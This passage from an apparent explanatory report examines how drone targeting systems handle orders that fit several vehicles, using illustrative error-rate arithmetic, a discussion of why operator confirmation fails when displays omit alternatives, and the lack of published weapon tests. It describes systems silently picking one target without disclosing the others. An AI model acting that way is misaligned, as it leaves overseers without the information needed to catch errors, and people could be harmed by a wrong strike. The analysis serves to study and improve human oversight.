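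A designer can use tested error rates instead. Suppose, only to show the arithmetic, that a drone's ambiguity checker has the same detection and false alarm rates as the household robot in the earlier example, and that 20 of every 100 orders again fit two objects. The checker passes about 89 of the 100 orders as clear, and about 6.7 of those lead to the wrong vehicle, so a passed order has a 7.6% chance of error.

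If a mistake counts as 1,000 units of harm and a delay as 5, acting without confirmation has an expected harm of 76. The system should therefore ask for confirmation of every order, including those that seem clear. Skipping confirmation after a "clear" verdict would be justified only if the checker detected more than 96% of the ambiguous orders at the same false alarm rate. A checker good enough for a household robot could provide almost no justification for skipping confirmation in an attack.

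### Does human confirmation solve the problem?

One could object that none of this matters if a person confirms every target, and confirmation is a strong safeguard in many cases. An operator who has seen both vans and wants the grey one will probably reject a picture of the white one. The operator can also object before anything happens, unlike a household user who finds out when the arm moves.

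But the safeguard depends on what the operator knows and what the display shows. The screen might show a box around the white van and the words "Vehicle by the wall. Confirm?" The operator may be working from a description that an observer sent by radio and may never have seen either van. The boxed vehicle is by the wall, so the operator confirms it. The operator has checked that the white van fits the description, but not whether anything else does. A close-up that leaves out the grey van makes the ambiguity even harder to notice.

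In Liu and Yang's medicine test, a user who was offered only the visible boxes accepted one of them, which is a mild form of the same problem.

An average success rate for confirmation could mislead, as in this example with invented catch rates and case shares. Suppose there are the same 6.7 wrong choices per 100 orders. In 80% of cases, the person confirming has seen the target beforehand and catches 95% of the errors. In the other 20%, the person has only a relayed description and catches 10%. Confirmation then reduces the 6.7 wrong choices to about 1.5, but about four in five of the remaining errors come from relayed descriptions. A test in which operators always chose their own targets would miss most of them.

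A better display would show every vehicle that fits the description, as the passenger touchscreen did in Deruyttere and colleagues' study of self-driving cars. But the software has to find the candidates first, and even the best models in CandVG missed many of them. If a display boxed only two of three matching vans, operators could become more confident that they had seen all the options.

Another option depends less on the software. The operator could mark the target on a wide, unlabeled video image before the system shows its own choice, and the system would stop if the two differed. This prevents the system's box from influencing the operator. It also makes the description largely unnecessary, since the mark identifies the target. An operator with only a relayed description would see two vans on the screen and have to ask the observer which one to mark, as a pilot would.

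This takes time, and the Orchestrator program is partly intended to reduce each operator's work. A person directing one drone can compare the picture with the surroundings, but someone who has to approve targets for several drones within seconds may do little more than check that each box contains a vehicle.

### Tests of weapon systems

No published test appears to measure silent selection in a weapon system. Such a test would need scenes where several targets fit the operator's words, a record of which one the operator meant, and a count of how often the system chose without telling the operator about the others. Swarm Forge had three tanks and three attack drones, so it could show that the drones divided the targets among themselves, but not that they would pick the right tank when the operator meant only one.

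Militaries may have run such tests without publishing them. The Orchestrator results could add evidence if they include orders that fit several vehicles. A high completion rate alone would not be enough, because a drone that reaches one of two matching vans may count as successful even if the operator meant the other.
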